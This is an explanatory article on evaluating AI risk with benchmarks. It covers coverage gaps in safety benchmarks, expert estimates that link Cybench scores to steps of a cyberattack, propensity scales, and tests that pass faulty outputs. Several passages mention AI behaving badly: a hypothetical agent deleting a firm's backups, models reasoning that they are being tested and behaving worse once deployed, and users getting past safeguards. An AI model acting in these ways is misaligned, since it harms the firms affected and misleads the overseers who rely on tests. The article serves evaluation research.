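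Over 100,000 questions received the label for hallucination, the tendency to state false things as fact. Five categories received no questions at all:

- evading human oversight
- self-replication or self-improvement
- automated AI research
- colluding with other AI systems
- conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems

These zeros describe only six benchmarks and don't measure how dangerous any model is. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics benchmarks, some of which seem relevant to automated AI research. They also note that developers commission confidential evaluations from outside organisations.

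As with the hand check of Claude conversations, the sample is too small to test rare categories. Only 17 of the 194,955 questions were labeled as testing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) capabilities, so the 597 sampled questions probably include none of them. Prandi and colleagues argue that the zeros would remain zeros even with considerable classification error. That seems likely, since exam questions rarely ask a model to copy itself, but the sample can't confirm it.

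Loose links appear when they combine the categories into four broad risks:

| Risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on a central capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN capabilities |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 on evading human oversight |

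The 88.2% comes almost entirely from questions on hallucination and bias, and it counts a question once for each relevant label. Most of the hallucination questions are ordinary factual questions from MMLU, and Prandi and colleagues note that the mapping treats any wrong answer to these as a hallucination. This mapping would make a model that is bad at history look like a manipulation risk and one that is good at history look safer than it is.

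One of the labels also looks wrong for many questions. The language model marked 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, although the exam consists of academic questions. It also gave the hallucination label to 1,852 questions and the unreliability label to 1,855, so it probably attached the same three labels to most of the exam. Prandi and colleagues instead take the harmful-use count to mean that the risk has a high priority in the exam. Harmful-use questions, nearly all from this exam, make up more than half of the CBRN total.

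MMLU's weight is also misleading because the corpus has 115,700 MMLU questions, while the test on which developers report scores has about 14,000. The rest seem to be mostly practice questions distributed with the test.

Benchmarks designed for safety testing have gaps too. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) mapped 210 such benchmarks and found that most test for risks defined in advance, using fixed triggers such as known jailbreak prompts. It recommends that each benchmark list the risks it excludes and its assumptions about deployment. Good coverage of a risk isn't enough to judge it, either. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) rates the coverage of tool misuse as high, but says agent safety benchmarks lead to contradictory conclusions because they differ in what they measure and how.

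### Turning a benchmark score into a step of an attack

Experts can link a benchmark to a real-world task without a text comparison. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this for one step of a cyberattack in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. In their scenario, a criminal group has got into a large company's systems through a fraudulent email and now has to create and install malware. The researchers told security experts that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI.

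They then showed the experts five exercises from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking challenges. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours to solve these five. For each exercise, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if its language model could solve that exercise but nothing harder. The experts then discussed and revised their estimates.

The estimates were 30% to 35% with the models of the time and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises. The experts disagreed widely and had only 15 minutes per exercise. Seven of them answered every question, and the researchers discarded answers from two experts who had misread the questions.

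The experts had to judge how much the skill helps an attacker, which a similarity score doesn't measure, and give a reason that others can dispute.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the method to nine complete attack scenarios. In outline, the expected annual loss in each is

N × A × P × D

where N is the number of attackers, A is how many attacks each attempts per year, P is the chance that an attack succeeds and D is the damage from a successful one. A text link between a benchmark and an attack bears on P at most. It contains nothing about how many criminals would use the system or how much a victim would lose.

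The chance of success is itself a product of steps, such as getting in, running code and stealing data:

P = Π_i P(s_i | s_{i−1}, B)

Here s_i is success at step i, and B is the hardest benchmark task that the attacker's AI can solve. The formula multiplies together the chances of succeeding at each step, given success at the previous one. The model takes B from Cybench or from BountyBench, which tests how well AI can find, exploit and fix real software flaws.

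Nine experts made estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small firm. Each expert made 50 estimates, covering five benchmark tasks for each of ten factors. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a confidence level. The experts then met to discuss their differences and estimated everything again. Simulations combined the estimates into a range of annual losses.

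For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five different experts to make the estimates, which one human expert reviewed. In the ransomware scenario, which human experts also estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average. But its estimates of quantities such as damage were often lower than theirs, by up to 70%. The human experts' estimates implied a much larger rise in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large.

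Small disagreements about the factors become large disagreements about the expected loss because the factors multiply. If AI raised each of ten factors by 10%, the expected loss would be 2.6 times as high, and if it raised each by 20%, the loss would be 6.2 times as high.

Some results also depend less on the benchmark than the method suggests. The largest estimated increase in risk with 2025 AI was for phishing, although neither benchmark tests social engineering. Claude's explanations cited AI's skill at writing personalised emails, so the increase seems to come from Claude's existing assumptions about AI rather than from the benchmark scores.

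The researchers say no objective data connect a benchmark score to a change in any of these factors, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also leave out defenders' responses and assume attackers can get past the AI's safeguards. If safeguards stopped nine in ten attackers from using the system, its contribution to the risk would be roughly a tenth as large. B is also uncertain, because cybersecurity scores can change a lot with the settings. The model is most useful for showing which estimates the experts dispute, and a reviewer can use its four factors as a list of what to ask for besides a score.

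### What a model can do and what it tends to do

In the cyber model, a person decides to attack. To judge what an agent might do by itself, the reviewer also needs to know how often it would try. Suppose one agent tries to delete a firm's backups in 0.1% of its runs and succeeds in 90% of those attempts. Another tries in 5% of runs and succeeds in 30% of those attempts. The second agent scores much lower on a test of deleting backups but destroys them in 1.5% of runs, compared with 0.09% for the first.

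A capability score can't stand in for a measure of safety propensity. *PropensityBench* (2025), which gives models dangerous tools and puts them under pressure to finish a task, found that general capability was largely unrelated to safety propensity. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a more capable model is safer or that a weaker one is harmless.

Propensities also need a different kind of scale, because a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of choosing between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second is worth the most on average, at $15, but a very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500.

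They describe the chance of choosing well as

P(success) = A × 1/(1 + e^{−k(θ − l)}) × 1/(1 + e^{−k(u − θ)})

where θ is the model's tendency, l and u are the ends of the range in which it does well, and k sets how sharply success falls outside that range. The constant A makes the highest probability 1. In the money example, the scale runs from −3 (very risk-seeking) to 3 (very risk-averse), and the range is −3 to 1. With their standard scaling, a model at −1 almost always chooses well, one at 1 does so about half the time, and one at 3 only about 4% of the time.

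Researchers tested models for four tendencies: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red or blue, and answering beyond what they know. They wrote about 250 questions for each, keeping them easy so that mistakes would reflect the tendency rather than a lack of ability. They then used system prompts to push 12 models towards either extreme. In most cases the measured tendency followed the prompt closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9. A result obtained with one system prompt may therefore not hold for the same model once a firm adds its own.

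Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether tendencies help to predict success. Adding ratings for three of the tendencies to ADeLe's 18 demand ratings raised the average AUROC by 0.019 on new benchmarks and by 0.0015 on familiar ones. The smaller gain could be due to chance, and even the larger one is small. But the benchmarks consisted of exams and similar questions, where recklessness can do little damage. They expect tendencies to matter more for agents on long tasks, but they haven't tested this.

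None of the four tendencies directly measures willingness to cause harm. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) builds on this work with rubrics and questions for a more general set of tendencies, so researchers don't have to invent a new scale for each problem.

Tests of harmful tendencies are also hard to interpret. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) lists three problems: a model may reason that it is being tested, play the role a scenario seems to call for, or act on an ambiguous instruction. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave worse in deployment, and some of the bad behavior seen in tests may come from confusion. For misuse by people, the relevant tendency is refusing harmful requests, which testers should measure while someone is trying to get past the refusals.

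### What the score inspected

Even a correct link to a well-run benchmark supports only claims about what the scoring checked. *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the report for every benchmark state the kind of work the benchmark represents, the test setting and the work product it scores. Together, these limit what can be claimed from a score.

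To label tasks by the kind of work involved, they sorted 12,464 O*NET task statements into 18 activities, such as analysis, advising and record-keeping. They consider labels such as "legal" too broad, because a field contains many activities, and labels such as "summarisation" too narrow, because a summary is usually only part of the work.

The setting matters because benchmark designers often do part of the task for the system, such as finding the right documents. A high score on SWE-bench shows that an agent can write a patch that passes the tests for a given problem in a given repository, but not that it can clarify requirements, review other people's code or plan a release.

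Hua and colleagues' clearest example of incomplete scoring comes from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. One task is to write a script that uploads a file of users to cloud storage. They wrote three faulty versions: one uploaded five invented users, another uploaded only the first row, and the third scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests. When they added one check against the original file, all three failed and the correct script still passed.

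They then read the test code for all 25 public tasks of this type and found that in 13 of them, an output with the wrong contents could pass every test. Two people who judged the tasks separately agreed on 21 of the 25. This doesn't show how often AI systems make such errors. If a tenth of the agent's passes in the purchasing example were really failures, its 90% score would fall to 81%, and the lower limit over all 100 tasks would fall from 28.8% to 25.9%.

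Hua and colleagues distinguish these gaps from work that a benchmark was never claimed to test. One GDPval assignment is to create a tool that assesses the risk of applicants for government grants. The instructions require the tool to work for all types of applicant, but the public scoring rubric doesn't check this, so the scoring has a gap. The rubric also doesn't check whether the tool fits an office's approval process, which isn't part of the assignment. The score can still be valid for the assignment without that check, but a reviewer who cares about approvals needs other evidence.

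### What to ask before accepting a link

How much evidence a reviewer should ask for depends on the decision. If the aim is only to find gaps in testing, a text link can be enough, because the worst outcome is usually an unnecessary test or a gap that goes unnoticed for longer. The reviewer should ask which benchmarks the search covered, and should request a few example questions from every category reported as covered, including rare categories, and a manual check for both missed and wrong links. Ten examples from Humanity's Last Exam would probably have exposed the doubtful label in the EU mapping. Entries without a link should be marked "not tested" rather than "low risk".

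To compare risks and set priorities, the reviewer also needs estimates of how often each task will come up and how much harm a failure would do. An untested task with severe consequences should usually rank above a well-tested one with a mediocre score. If experts supplied the estimates, the reviewer should see their individual ranges and reasons as well as the average. It also helps to check whether the order changes when another model or person makes the links. If a hazard moves from third to thirtieth, the ranking is too unstable to decide how to spend the testing budget.

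For approving a deployment, a text link isn't enough, even when the link is right and the score is high. The reviewer should ask to see:

- direct tests on a random sample of the real tasks, using the same model version, system prompt, tools and safeguards as the deployment
- separate results for the tasks where a failure would be most costly, with enough attempts to support the claimed failure rate
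- evidence that the scoring rejects wrong work, such as deliberately faulty outputs that it caught
- tests of what the system tends to do under pressure, and of whether determined users can get past its safeguards
- figures for how many errors the people checking its work catch, and a plan for stopping or reversing its actions
- the failure rate that the firm would accept, written down before the tests

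If the firm in the purchasing example has only its links and a benchmark score of 90%, the reviewer can't rule out a success rate of 28.8%, even generously assuming that success carries over. The reviewer could still approve a limited trial on tasks where a person checks every result before it takes effect, and use the trial to collect the missing evidence. The trial should exclude changes to suppliers' bank details until the agent has passed tests specific to that task.
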